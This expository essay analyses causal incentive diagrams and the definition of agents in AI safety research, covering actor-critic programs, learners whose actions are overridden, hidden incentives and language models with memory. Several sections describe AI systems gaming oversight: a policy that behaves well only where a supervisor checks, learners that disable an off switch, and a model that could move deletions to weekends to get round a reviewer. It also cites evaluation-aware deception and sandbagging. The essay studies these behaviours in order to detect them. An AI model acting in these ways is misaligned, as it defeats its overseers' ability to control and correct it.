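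This deals with side effects, which path-specific objectives don't. But someone has to measure people's preferences and choose the baseline, and *Constructive Alignment* says the right baseline depends on cultural and developmental context. Also, if designers enforce the limit by subtracting a penalty from the reward, opinions affect utility again, so the graph admits a control incentive on them. The system would have a reason to keep people's opinions near the baseline, even if they would otherwise have changed their minds for their own reasons.

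### Changes of policy with no goal behind them

The recommender's policy changes because choosing different posts yields more reward. A policy can also change without any gain, by switching between equally good options, so Kenton and colleagues assume that agents always break ties the same way.

Training the same system twice can produce different policies even when neither performs better. Suppose users click on posts about sport and cookery equally often. A company could train the same recommender twice and get one that shows sport and another that shows cookery, simply because the two runs started from different random numbers. If users had become easier to sway after the first run, an experimenter might think the recommender had adapted to that, even though it had no incentive to switch between topics that get equal clicks.

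One useful check is to retrain the system several times without changing anything and see how often the policy changes anyway. Another is to calculate what the old policy would earn after the change. When s rises from 0.2 to 0.6 in the invented example, a recommender that stuck to neutral posts would earn 0.5 instead of 0.58, so it has a reason to switch. A recommender that went from sport to cookery would have earned the same by staying with sport.

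Mechanisms can also change together because they share a cause. Suppose some countries teach schoolchildren to recognize manipulation and also ban polarising posts. Users there are hard to sway and recommenders show them neutral posts, while users in other countries are easy to sway and recommenders show them polarising posts. Someone who compared the countries might conclude that recommenders adapt to susceptibility, when the ban explains the whole difference in what they show. Kenton and colleagues' procedure avoids this mistake because the experimenter changes susceptibility without changing the law. A researcher who can only collect data from different countries can't separate the two in this way.

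Even an experiment can reveal a causal link that serves no goal. Suppose easily swayed users scroll for longer and overload a server, which then shows a stored list of posts, most of them polarising. If an experimenter made users easier to sway, the feed would become more polarising, even though nothing selects the posts for their effects. The decision test would show that this link serves no goal, because the server would still switch to the stored list if users saw the same feed whatever the system chose. The experimenter can run that test only if they can stop the system's choice of posts from affecting users.

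## What happens when the wrong part of a system is called the agent?

The graph of the recommender rewarded for predicted clicks was labeled correctly but left something out. An incentive analysis can also fail because a label is wrong. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a common kind of learning program with two parts, where the wrong choice of agent causes the analysis to miss an obvious incentive.

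### An actor and a critic

An actor-critic program splits a reinforcement learning task between two learners. The critic estimates how much reward each possible action would bring, and the actor chooses an action. Kenton and colleagues describe a version with a single step and six variables:

- Q is the critic's list of scores, one for each action.
- A is the actor's action.
- S is the state that results from the action.
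- R is the reward, which depends on the state.
- Y is the score the critic gave to the chosen action, written Q(A). This is the actor's utility.
- W is −(R − Y)², the critic's utility. It is highest when the score equals the reward.

Two routes lead to W. One is A → S → R → W, and in the other, Q and A both point to Y, which points to W. No arrow runs from Q to A, because the actor doesn't look up the scores before it acts. It learns over many rounds which action scores highest, so the scores shape its policy.

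Suppose such a program steers a robot mouse on the same ice as before, towards the same cheese. An accurate critic gives "right" a score of 0.7 and "left" a score of 0.3, so the actor goes right. The reward is 1 in 70% of rounds and 0 in the rest, so W averages

−(0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7²) = −0.21,

which is the best that any fixed score for "right" can achieve. If somebody permanently moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, the critic revises its scores and the actor starts to go left. (W penalises errors only about the chosen action, so a critic could go on underrating an action that the actor never tried. Programs like this usually make the actor try other actions now and then.)

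### Christiano's objection

Kenton and colleagues report that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, questioned the reliability of incentive analysis in a 2019 private communication because a seemingly reasonable model of this program can give the wrong answer. The actor only follows the critic's advice, so the modeller treats the critic as the only agent. This makes Q the decision, W the utility, and A a chance variable.

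By the criterion of Everitt and colleagues, a control incentive on the state requires a directed path from Q through S to W. The only directed path from Q to W is Q → Y → W, so the diagram admits no control incentive on the state or the reward. Yet the program steers both, since it takes the mouse to wherever the cheese usually is.

The conclusion does follow from the diagram. If the actor's policy is fixed, changing the scores in a single round changes Y but not where the mouse goes. The scores affect the mouse's position only by changing the actor's policy over many rounds, and the diagram doesn't show policies.

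### Two agents or one?

Kenton and colleagues reply that the diagram mislabels the actor and that their procedure would have prevented the mistake. The actor's policy adapts to the mechanism of Y. For example, if the actor were rewarded for low scores instead of high ones, it would learn to choose the action with the lowest score. The critic's policy adapts to the mechanism of W in the same way. The edges representing these two dependencies are terminal, so Algorithm 2 labels A and Q as decisions, with Y and W as their respective utilities. No terminal edge connects the two pairs, so they belong to different agents.

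The experiments also show that the ice influences the actor only through the critic. If an experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse usually slips but holds the critic's scores fixed, the actor keeps going right. If the critic can learn about the change, it revises its scores and the actor changes direction. So the graph has an arrow from the ice's mechanism to the critic's policy and another from the critic's policy to the actor's policy, but no direct arrow from the ice's mechanism to the actor's policy.

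The correct diagram can't be used to determine the program's incentives, because it has two agents and Everitt and colleagues define a control incentive only for diagrams with one decision. Kenton and colleagues get the expected answer from a coarser graph, A → S → R, which leaves out the critic and both utilities. In this graph, A is the decision and the reward R is its utility, so there is a control incentive on both the state S and the reward. Kenton and colleagues regard both graphs as accurate descriptions of the same program at different levels of detail.

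This answers the objection to that diagram, but the wider problem now lies in the choice of variables. A modeller who thinks of the actor as simply carrying out advice could easily leave out Y alone. The actor's policy would still adapt to the critic's scores, but it would also keep adapting after an experimenter cut the action off from S and W, because the actor would still learn to choose the highest-scoring action. The arrow would therefore fail the decision test, and Algorithm 2 would label A as a chance variable. The critic would then be the only agent, as in the diagram behind Christiano's objection, even though the modeller ran the procedure correctly.

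Kenton and colleagues' results don't rule this out. Even their weaker conditions for finding a decision require the graph to contain either the decision's utility or a variable between the decision and that utility. This graph contains neither for the actor.

However, checking the condition for trusting incentive analysis does reveal the problem. The graph without Y violates this condition because it treats A as a chance variable, but A's mechanism depends on the critic's policy.

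| Variables in the graph | Agents found | Control incentive on the state | Meets the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | Actor and critic | Not defined | Yes |
| All except Y | Critic only | No | No |
| A, S and R | The program as a whole | Yes | Yes |

A modeller who checks the condition can therefore reject the misleading graph. But the check doesn't identify which variables to add or remove, and Kenton and colleagues already knew which incentive the coarse graph should show.

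### Incentives for several agents

In their forum post, Kenton and colleagues say that an incentive concept for several agents should capture the joint influence of the actor and critic on the state and reward. Hammond and colleagues also call extending incentives to several agents an important next step. They suggest asking whether an agent has a given incentive in at least one rational outcome of the game, such as a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing only its own policy.

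Applying the existing definition to each agent separately misses their joint influence on the state. The actor's action affects its utility only through A → Y when the critic's policy is fixed, and the critic's scores affect its utility only through Q → Y → W when the actor's policy is fixed. Neither path passes through the state, so neither agent has a control incentive on it. Yet together they steer the mouse, because the critic learns which action brings more reward and the actor learns to choose that action.

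Treating the actor and critic as one agent that maximizes Y + W doesn't work either. The path A → S → R → W would then give the agent a control incentive on the state, but the agent would also gain from inflating its scores, which the real critic has no reason to do. An accurate score of 0.7 for going right gives an expected total of 0.7 − 0.21 = 0.49. A score of 1.2 raises the average squared error from 0.21 to 0.46, but the expected total still rises to 1.2 − 0.46 = 0.74.

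Later work doesn't seem to have filled the gap. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* covers several agents, but is about interventions rather than incentives. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines intention, which concerns an agent's reasons for choosing its policy. An agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if the outcome is downstream of its decision and helps it get utility. The mouse's position isn't downstream of the critic's scores and doesn't affect the actor's utility, so neither agent would intend to move the mouse.

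*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) uses a broader notion of an incentive to influence that includes accidental side effects. This changes which kinds of influence count, but doesn't give a way to attribute influence to several agents together.

*MONA* still used the single-decision criterion in 2025. If developers used a learned model for the overseer's approval and kept fitting it to later results, the method would resemble an actor-critic program, with approval in place of the critic's scores. A diagram that showed only the acting system as an agent could then leave out an incentive in the same way.

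### Where the procedure itself goes wrong

Kenton and colleagues describe two cases in which their procedure returns the wrong game graph. Both violate Theorem 1's assumption about how decisions and utilities group into agents.

In an assistance game, for example, a robot helps a human whose preferences it can't observe directly. The human and the robot share one utility, which depends on what both of them do. Algorithm 1 produces the correct mechanised graph, but Algorithm 2 treats the human and the robot as one agent because terminal edges link both to the same utility. This matters for safety because we can't ask whether the robot has an incentive to influence the human if the human's choices count as the agent's own decisions.

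Kenton and colleagues suggest that a condition called sufficient recall might help to distinguish one agent from two. An agent has sufficient recall if its decision rules don't depend on one another in a cycle. Suppose a human wants either tea or coffee and points left or right, and a robot sees only the gesture. The best way to point depends on how the robot interprets gestures, and the best interpretation depends on how the human points. A single agent that remembered which drink it wanted wouldn't need to signal its choice to itself, so the cycle suggests that there are two agents.

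In the other case, an agent's action can't affect its own utility. Suppose a baker chooses how good to make each loaf, and a customer orders each day's bread before knowing how good it will be. The quality affects how much the customer enjoys the bread, but if good bread costs no more to make, the baker's income depends only on the order. Today's loaf can't change today's order, so no path leads from the baker's decision to the baker's income. But the customer will order more from a baker who usually bakes well, so the baker's policy affects the income.

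Kenton and colleagues' assumptions rule out agents that learn to influence their utility through their policies. Algorithm 2 therefore labels both the quality of the bread and the baker's income as chance variables, and fails to identify the baker as an agent. Kenton and colleagues leave open which agents learn to influence their utility this way.

Whether an agent takes this route into account depends partly on its decision theory, its method for judging which choice is best. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) compare several such methods in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*. An agent using causal decision theory considers the effect of changing its action, do(D = d), given what it observes, while an agent using functional decision theory considers the effect of changing its policy, do(D̃ = d̃).

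Newcomb's problem illustrates the difference. A person can take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box containing $1,000. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has put $1 million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the person would take just that box. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes because the action can't change what is already in them. Functional decision theory recommends leaving the transparent box because the policy affects the prediction. By its calculation, taking only the opaque box gives an expected $990,000, compared with $11,000 for taking both.

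A baker has no reason to bake well if he considers only the effect of a single loaf, but he does if he considers the effect of his policy for baking. MacDermott and colleagues expect AI systems to face such situations more often than humans do, because other agents can copy or inspect a system's code.

The critic could also influence its utility through its policy. Suppose the robot mouse can stay in the middle square, which never has cheese. The critic could score both moves at −1 and staying at 0. The actor would then learn to stay, the reward would be 0 as predicted, and W would rise from an average of −0.21 to 0. An ordinary critic wouldn't discover this, because it only adjusts its scores towards observed rewards. But a critic that learned how its scores affect the actor might discover it, at least if the actor rarely tried other actions. It would then have a reason to keep the mouse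 away from the cheese, which neither of Kenton and colleagues' graphs would show.

### One variable, three labels

Kenton and colleagues say that "decision" and "utility" are meaningful only relative to the variables in the model. In their thermometer example, leaving out the blueprint turns the thermometer from a chance variable into a decision. Leaving out the correctness of the readings instead turns it into a utility, because the designer chooses the blueprint to get a particular kind of thermometer.

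Kenton and colleagues advise that it should be clear how to measure and intervene on each variable, and that no variable's value should logically rule out a value of another. Each variable should also represent either a means of influence for an agent or something inherently valuable. To apply that last principle, a modeller must already have some idea of which parts of the system are agents. One who didn't think of the actor as an agent would see no reason to include Y.

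Kenton expected coarse-graining to preserve whether any agent is present, but not the number of agents or the labels. He had no results to support this. The paper is more cautious and says that the level of coarse-graining may affect whether agents are discovered at all.

The examples above fit Kenton's expectation. The actor-critic program has two agents in one graph and one in another, and every thermometer graph has an agent. But the expectation can't hold for every way of leaving variables out. If the mouse's graph contains only its choice of direction and its footprints, the procedure finds no agent, because the mouse doesn't adapt to the snow. Incentive analysis also needs the right agent to remain. The only agent in the graph without Y is the critic, which has no control incentive on the state.

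### Does agency depend on a frame?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that one can judge whether a system is an agent only relative to a reference frame, a set of arbitrary commitments. They start from four conditions for agency: the system must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue philosophically, without a formal proof, that each condition depends on the frame.

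For the source of action, they rely on Kenton and colleagues' point about the choice of variables, claiming that in some cases one plausible set of variables reveals an agent and another doesn't. Kenton and colleagues' actor-critic and thermometer graphs don't establish this, since all of them contain an agent. The man with the broken sprinkler is a better example.

The argument is weaker for goals and adaptation. Abel and colleagues note that a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20°C could be said to have that temperature as its goal. But the thermostat, considered apart from whoever made it, fails the causal definition because it wouldn't adapt. They also argue that whether a fixed policy counts as adaptive depends on which changes in behaviour one considers. Kenton and colleagues settle this by counting only changes of policy. This is arguably a commitment too, but the definition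 fixes it for every system, so it isn't left to the modeller.

The agent's boundary does seem to depend on the frame. Abel and colleagues cite an example from Nan Jiang of a learning algorithm that uses a neural network. One could draw the agent's boundary around the whole network or only its last few layers, and the optimal policy can depend on this choice. Likewise, in the actor-critic example, one could draw the boundary around the critic or the whole program.

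Even so, "arbitrary" seems too strong. Someone who wants to know whether the program will influence the state can reject the graph without Y, because the supposed chance variable A adapts to the critic. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, but mention that one could judge frames by how well they predict or explain behaviour. By that standard, the coarse graph is the simplest way to predict where the mouse will go if the cheese moves. The two-agent graph is more useful for predicting failures, such as the mouse repeatedly going the wrong way because the critic underrates an action that the actor rarely tries.

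## Does a system that does not adapt still have an incentive?

Everitt and colleagues define an incentive as a property of a decision problem. The problem can therefore have an incentive that the system facing it never acts on, either because the system learns in a way that misses it or because the system has stopped learning.

### Learning algorithms that ignore overrides

In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) studied reinforcement learning programs whose actions can change before they take effect. For example, a human might stop a self-driving car from driving off the road, or a damaged motor might turn a robot the wrong way.

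An ordinary reinforcement learning task consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving between states. Langlois and Everitt add a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that action a is taken in state s when the program's policy is π. If nothing overrides the program's choice, this is the policy's probability of choosing a in s. Because the function depends on the whole policy, it can describe a supervisor who checks how the program would behave in other states before letting it act.

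Whether a program learns to take overrides into account depends on how it learns. Q-learning keeps a table with a score for every action in every state, and its scores converge to values that satisfy

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)],

where R is the reward, s′ is the next state and γ is a discount on later rewards. The program then picks the action with the highest score. P_A doesn't appear in the equation, so the program learns the same policy as it would without overrides. When a supervisor replaces an action, the program updates the score of the action that took place and leaves the score of its own choice alone. (For the scores to converge, every action must still take place often enough in every state.)

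Suppose a robot mouse learns like this on the ice, and somebody crosses two wires so that the command "right" sends it left and vice versa. The mouse updates the score for the direction it actually moves, so the score for "right" stays near 0.7 and the score for "left" stays near 0.3. It therefore keeps giving the command "right", heads left, and reaches the cheese only 30% of the time. If it instead updated the score for the command it gave, the score for "right" would fall to 0.3 and it would switch to "left".

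Sarsa is similar to Q-learning, but it uses the score of the next action instead of the highest score. With overrides, the "next action" could be the one the policy would have chosen or the one that took place. Langlois and Everitt call the first version virtual Sarsa and show that it ignores overrides, as Q-learning does. The second version, empirical Sarsa, takes account of overrides in later steps but not in the current one. Evolution strategies try many policies and favour those that earn the most reward, rather than scoring single actions, so they take account of any override that affects reward.

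In the main experiment, a program chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, but one time in ten it gets the opposite of its choice. It can complete the task honestly, for a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, or exploit a flaw in the reward function, for 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Before the program acts in reality, a supervisor simulates its policy. If the policy exploits the flaw in simulation, the supervisor aborts the real task, and the program gets −3.

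The table gives the policies that the algorithms learned in all 100 training runs. The average reward per episode follows from the rewards above.

| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
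| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

An honest policy that chose reality would earn an average reward of 1.8. Evolution strategies earned more by behaving well only where the supervisor was checking. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low reward, because they make the flaw in the reward function obvious to the supervisor.

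Whether ignoring overrides is safer depends on the environment. In a second environment, a program could disable its off switch, and in a third it could drink whisky, which made its later actions partly random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky, while empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled the off switch but avoided the whisky. Designers can sometimes get good behaviour in both cases by choosing what the program records. If it records the action it chose before the whisky interfered, Q-learning treats the whisky's effect as part of the environment and learns to avoid drinking it.

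Later work on safety filters, which replace dangerous actions, makes this choice in different ways. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises that a critic should learn from the action that was taken, not only from the unsafe one the policy proposed. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) explains that some algorithms must store the proposed action, while others can store either the proposed action or the one taken, and warns that a program trained with a filter may come to depend on it and perform badly without it. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), the filter is part of the environment, and the learner is "agnostic" to it. But the learner can still adapt to the filter, because the rewards for its proposals depend on what the filter does.

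Langlois and Everitt's proofs cover only programs that store their scores in a table, and their experiments use very small simulated worlds. Their model is still in use, though. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026), a paper on drones, calls it the closest formal abstraction of the interruptions it studies.

### Does the robot mouse have an incentive?

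Langlois and Everitt explain these results in terms of incentives, using a diagram of the problem that each algorithm ends up solving, which may differ from the problem it faces. The diagram for evolution strategies admits a response incentive on the override function. A program can gain in two ways. It can steer towards states where overrides constrain it less, for example by disabling its off switch, or it can choose a policy that doesn't trigger the override. A partial diagram for empirical Sarsa admits only the first. In the diagram for Q-learning, the chosen actions always take place, so there is no override to avoid.

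Langlois and Everitt treated the policy itself as a decision, with an information link from the override function, which could wrongly suggest that the program sees each override before it acts. Kenton and colleagues later redrew the diagram, making each action a decision D and adding a chance variable X for the action that takes place. The dependence on overrides then becomes an arrow from X̃ to D̃, so what Langlois and Everitt called a response to overrides is an adaptation in the redrawn graph.

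A lack of adaptation rules out a control incentive only if the system would play optimally after every change. In the redrawn graph, every path from D to the utility passes through X, so the graph admits a control incentive on X, and an optimal policy would adapt to X̃ under some setting of the other mechanisms. With the wires crossed, for example, the best policy is to give the command "left", which sends the mouse right and gets the cheese 70% of the time. The robot mouse that records only what took place never adapts to its wiring, although it does adapt if the cheese moves. An experimenter might therefore wrongly conclude that it has no incentive to control which way it heads.

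Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) give terms for this gap in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. An incentive for some behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would come to behave that way more often than chance, and otherwise it is *hidden*. It is *pursued* if the learner actually behaves that way. In these terms, the robot's incentive to correct for its wiring is present but hidden. Langlois and Everitt would say that the problem the robot solves doesn't have the incentive. Both descriptions fit the facts, but calling the incentive "hidden" makes it clearer that a change in the learning algorithm could reveal it.

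### How a change in training can reveal an incentive

Krueger and colleagues studied programs that change the data they later receive. A recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks can raise its score by improving its predictions, but also by making its users more predictable or driving away the unpredictable ones. Developers often hide the incentive to influence users by training the program on immediate results only. Krueger and colleagues built two simple tests of whether that incentive stays hidden.

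In the first test, a program predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so its best immediate prediction is zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number in the next round will be exactly zero. A program fails the test to the extent that it makes worse predictions now to get an easier task later.

In the second test, a program repeatedly plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting raises its reward by 0.5 in the present round but lowers it by 1 in the next. A program that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The designers want the program to consider only the present reward, so it passes if it defects.

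Ordinary learning algorithms passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the learners often failed, although the performance measure hadn't changed. Krueger and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that selecting among learners after several rounds favours behaviour that increases later rewards. The second is that a learner that is cooperating now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so cooperation tends to coincide with high present rewards.

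The second effect can arise without any selection among learners. Krueger and colleagues ran Q-learning on the prisoner's dilemma with no weight on future rewards, and it learned to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. When the score for defecting rises above the score for cooperating, the program starts to defect repeatedly. Most of its defections then follow other defections and earn −0.5, which lowers the score for defecting again. These failures occurred only when the program started with an invented memory of a bad result from defecting. Without that memory, it always learned to defect. Still, the algorithm that ignored overrides in Langlois and Everitt's experiments could pick up an incentive that its designers had tried to hide.

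As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues move each learner to a different copy of the environment after every round, so that another learner benefits from its cooperation. This prevented the Q-learning failures and reduced cooperation in most of the other cases to nearly the ordinary level, although one combination of settings still produced up to 20% cooperation.

It didn't work in their simulated recommender, which Farquhar and colleagues later used to test path-specific objectives. There, population-based training raised accuracy sooner, but users' interests also drifted sooner and further. Compared with ordinary training at the same accuracy, population-based training caused more drift when accuracy was above 60% and less when it was lower. So a test on a weak system could miss an incentive that a stronger one would act on.

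In the prisoner's dilemma, each learner considered only its present reward, but the process that selected among the learners favoured cooperation. So whether cooperation counts as adaptation to later rewards depends on whether one looks at a single learner or at the process that selected it.

### The thermostat and its designers

Kenton and colleagues imagine changing a thermostat's heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches the heater on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder. Because its rule doesn't change, the thermostat is not an agent under their definition. But if its designers had known about the change, they would probably have built a thermostat with a different rule, so the thermostat together with its creation process is an agent.

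Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning in the same way. Most programs would follow a different policy only if someone retrained them in a different environment, so the training process counts as an agent, but in general the finished policy doesn't. They regard it as an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that made them, though they admit that having to consider this process may seem inconvenient.

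It also matters how far back the creation process goes. A factory that makes the same thermostat every day wouldn't adapt to the reversed heaters; only the people who can change the design would.

The thermostat is not clearly an agent on other accounts either. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) classifies it as a "delegated system" because it has a target temperature but only compares the room's temperature with it. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, which adopts the causal definition, describes the thermostat as reactive, with a model implicit in its design. MacDermott and colleagues, however, interpret agency as "acting as if trying to direct the world in some particular direction". A thermostat seems to fit that description as long as the heater works normally.

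### Whose incentive does a frozen policy carry out?

A frozen policy reflects the incentives of the problem it was made to solve. The thermostat's designers had to choose a rule for switching the heater on and off that would keep the room near, say, 20°C. Every good rule responds to the room's temperature, so the problem has a response incentive on temperature, and the thermostat follows one of these rules.

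After somebody reverses the heater, the problem still has a response incentive on temperature, but every good rule switches the heater on when the room is too warm. The thermostat still responds to temperature, but in the wrong direction. So even when a problem has a response incentive on a variable and the system responds to that variable, the incentive may not explain what the system does.

For a trained program, the original problem consists of the training environment and the reward that the developers wrote down, which may not be what they wanted. Suppose a company freezes the policy that evolution strategies found in Langlois and Everitt's experiment. It completes the task honestly in simulation, exploits the flaw in reality, and averages 2.7. The company could then change the supervision in either of two ways:

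- **No supervision.** The best policy would now exploit the flaw in simulation too, and average 2.8. The frozen policy still behaves honestly there, although this no longer earns it anything.
- **Supervision of the real task.** Suppose the supervisor stops simulating the policy and aborts any attempt to exploit the flaw in reality. The best policy would then complete the real task honestly and average 1.9. The frozen policy keeps trying to exploit the flaw and averages −2.7.

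The frozen policy doesn't adapt to either change, so it isn't an agent on the causal definition. Yet it behaves well in simulation because policies that misbehaved there during training received less reward. The developers didn't want a policy that behaves well only under supervision, so it would be misleading to call the incentive theirs. The incentive is a property of the problem that their reward and supervision created.

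A frozen policy can therefore be unsafe even though it isn't an agent. Incentive analysis is still useful, but the diagram should describe the problem the policy was trained on. The analysis's predictions should hold in deployment to the extent that training found a good policy and deployment resembles training. A diagram of a changed environment shows what a retrained system would gain, which can differ greatly from what the frozen one will do.

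### Reflexes, ants and proper agents

For living things, the creation process is evolution, and it is harder to say what adapted to what. Ryan Carey raised this problem in his comments on the forum post by Kenton and colleagues. He agreed that the definition works well once someone has divided the variables into object-level variables and mechanisms, since one can then check for a path from a utility's mechanism to a policy. He had doubts about applying it to physical systems that nobody has divided this way, such as a spinal reflex, or an ant that may be fighting because something in it represents a desire to save its queen.

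Everitt replied that humans would have evolved different reflexes in a different kind of world, so a spinal reflex "reflects an agentic decision by evolution". He gave the same answer for the ant's decision to fight. He compared the reflex to the thermostat, which inherits its agency from the humans who designed it.

He thought Carey's question about how accurate the ant's beliefs must be pointed to a different idea, which he called "proper agents". These are agentic in themselves and don't merely inherit agency from the evolution, design or training that made them. He thought an ant probably wouldn't quite qualify, but a human would, because humans can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. He called these thoughts "half-developed".

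Inherited agency does account for the reflex and the ant, because evolution needs no representation inside the animal, only the record left by which ancestors survived. The decision test also keeps the idea from covering everything. For example, it excludes a pebble, which would have a different shape in a faster river, but not because of any effect of that shape.

But the idea is still very broad, since by the same reasoning a thorn or a moth's colour is also a decision by evolution. It is also hard to test, because nobody can rerun the evolution of the spinal reflex in a changed environment the way an engineer can retrain a program.

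Carey's question about what counts as a policy also applies to proper agents. Humans learn, so they can adapt without evolving again. If a person's policy is their present habits, it changes throughout their life. One could instead define their policy as an inborn rule that turns a lifetime of experience into behaviour. What they learn is then another observation, and the policy never changes.

### Fixed weights and changing notes

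A language model with fixed weights can be described in either of these ways. Suppose a model looks for one document a day in one of two databases. Database A has the right document on 80% of days and database B on 50%. Each evening the model writes down which database it used and whether it found the document, and each morning it reads its notes. It usually picks the database with the better recent record, which is A, but occasionally tries the other. Then A permanently deteriorates and has the document on only 30% of days. As failures accumulate in the notes, the model switches to B, although nobody has changed its weights.

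The construction that Kenton and colleagues use to derive the graph of a bandit algorithm shows how to describe this switch. We draw two successive days, each with a choice and a result, and ask how the first day affects the second. The answer depends on where the arrows from the first day end:

- **At the second day's choice.** The notes are then something the model observes. Its policy is the rule in its weights, roughly "pick the database with the better record", which is the same before and after A deteriorates. The switch to B is a response.
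- **At the second day's policy.** The notes are then part of the policy, which used to be "usually pick A" and is now "usually pick B". If we remove the first day's choice and result and merge the two days' mechanisms, we get an arrow from the mechanism of the result to the policy. The switch to B is an adaptation.

Kenton and colleagues draw the arrows to the policy for the bandit algorithm. The bandit's code is as fixed as the model's weights, and only its record of past rewards changes. So anyone who counts the bandit algorithm as an agent should also count the model together with its notes as one. The model with its notes also comes close to being a proper agent in Everitt's sense, at least in its choice of database, because it adapts without further training.

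The two descriptions lead to different graphs for a single day. If the notes are part of the policy, the graph contains only the choice and the result. The policy adapts when A deteriorates, but there is no reason for it to change if both databases always give the same result. The arrow from the result's mechanism to the policy is therefore terminal, so the choice is a decision and the result is its utility.

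If the notes are a separate variable, the rule in the weights doesn't adapt to anything. The contents of the notes depend on how well the databases work, but they would even if the model never read them. The arrow for this dependence therefore fails the decision test, and the procedure finds no agent in the finished system.

| | Notes are part of the policy | Notes are a separate variable |
|---|---|---|
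| The policy | Which database to use | How to choose, given the notes |
| Switching to B | Adaptation | Response |
| Agent, without the training process | Yes | No |
| Meets the condition for trusting incentive analysis | Yes | No |

The last row matters if a modeller labels the choice as a decision anyway. If the notes are a separate variable, they affect the result only through the choice, so they are nonrequisite, meaning that an optimal model could ignore them. This is true as long as A works on 80% of days, because A is then the better choice whatever the notes contain. But ignoring the notes is a mistake if A might deteriorate. The modeller can account for this possibility by adding the databases' current reliability as a chance variable that affects both the notes and the result. The graph then admits a response incentive on reliability, like the umbrella owner's response to rain through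 a forecast.

Messages to the model raise the same issue. Kenton and colleagues say their method reliably classifies humans as agents because humans would usually adapt if suitably informed, and one can inform them in ordinary language. One can also tell the language model that A has deteriorated. If the message is a variable in the graph, switching to B is only a response to it, whether the model or a person makes the switch.

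The length of a round matters too. Suppose the model keeps no notes but can make several searches in one conversation and see their results. It might try A twice, fail, and move to B. Its policy has changed if each search is a round, but if each conversation is a round, it has followed one policy throughout and will start the next conversation with A again.

So the claim by Abel and colleagues that adaptivity depends on the frame is stronger here than it was for the thermostat. Kenton and colleagues' rule counts only changes of policy, so we can't apply it until we decide whether memory is part of the policy.

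For safety, it seems better to treat stored memory as part of the policy, because the graph then shows which changes in the world the deployed system can adapt to. Developers might otherwise assume that fixing the weights also fixes how the system reacts to oversight. Q-learning left its off switch alone partly because it updated only the scores of actions that took place. But a language model's notes can also include actions that it tried and a reviewer blocked. If the notes show that the reviewer blocks large deletions on weekdays but not at weekends, a model that does whatever its notes suggest will work could start making its deletions on Saturdays, without any change in its weights.

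## What can behavioural tests of deployed AI systems show?

A behavioural test can show whether a released model acts differently when the consequences of its actions change, at least in the settings tested. It is harder to show why the behaviour changed or what the model would do in other settings.

Take the model whose notes record that a reviewer blocks large deletions on weekdays but not at weekends. A company might want to know in advance whether the model would move its deletions to Saturday to get round the reviewer. The causal definition of agents suggests a test with three parts:

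1. Change the consequences. The tester builds a simulated workplace with a simulated reviewer, then reverses the schedule so that the reviewer blocks deletions at weekends.
2. Let the model find out. The tester can run the simulation for several weeks while the model keeps notes, or describe the new schedule in a message.
3. Check why the behaviour changed. Suppose the model now makes its deletions on weekdays. The tester repeats the original runs to see how much the timing varies anyway. The tester then describes the new schedule again, but adds that the reviewer only handles another team's files. If the model still avoids weekends, it isn't doing so to get its deletions through.

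The final run does the job of Kenton and colleagues' decision test, because the choice of day no longer affects whether a deletion succeeds.

An outside tester can arrange all three parts in a simulation, even if they can only send the model messages. They choose the instructions, the tools and what the tools return, and they can repeat each run many times. But they can't retrain the model under different consequences, so they can't find out what its training process would have adapted to. A tester who can download the weights could train the model further in a changed environment, but this would not show what the original training would have produced, and only the developer could rerun that training.

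The test also depends on the model treating the simulation as real. If the model detected signs of a test, it might leave the files alone on every day of the week. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that good behaviour becomes a weaker sign of alignment as models improve, because a system with misaligned goals may behave well when that serves those goals. It cites research on models that deceive or underperform during evaluations, arguably to avoid modification or oversight.

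### Incentives and intentions

Even a well-run behavioural test concerns a system's intentions, which are facts about why the system acts as it does, rather than incentives, which are facts about the task.

According to *The Reasons that Agents Act*, an agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if another action would be just as good for it when guaranteed to cause the same outcome. For example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob intends to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

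Let π be the agent's policy and π′ an alternative. In the simplest case, the agent intends the outcome of a variable X if

E(U under π) ≤ E(U under π′, with X fixed at the value it would have had under π).

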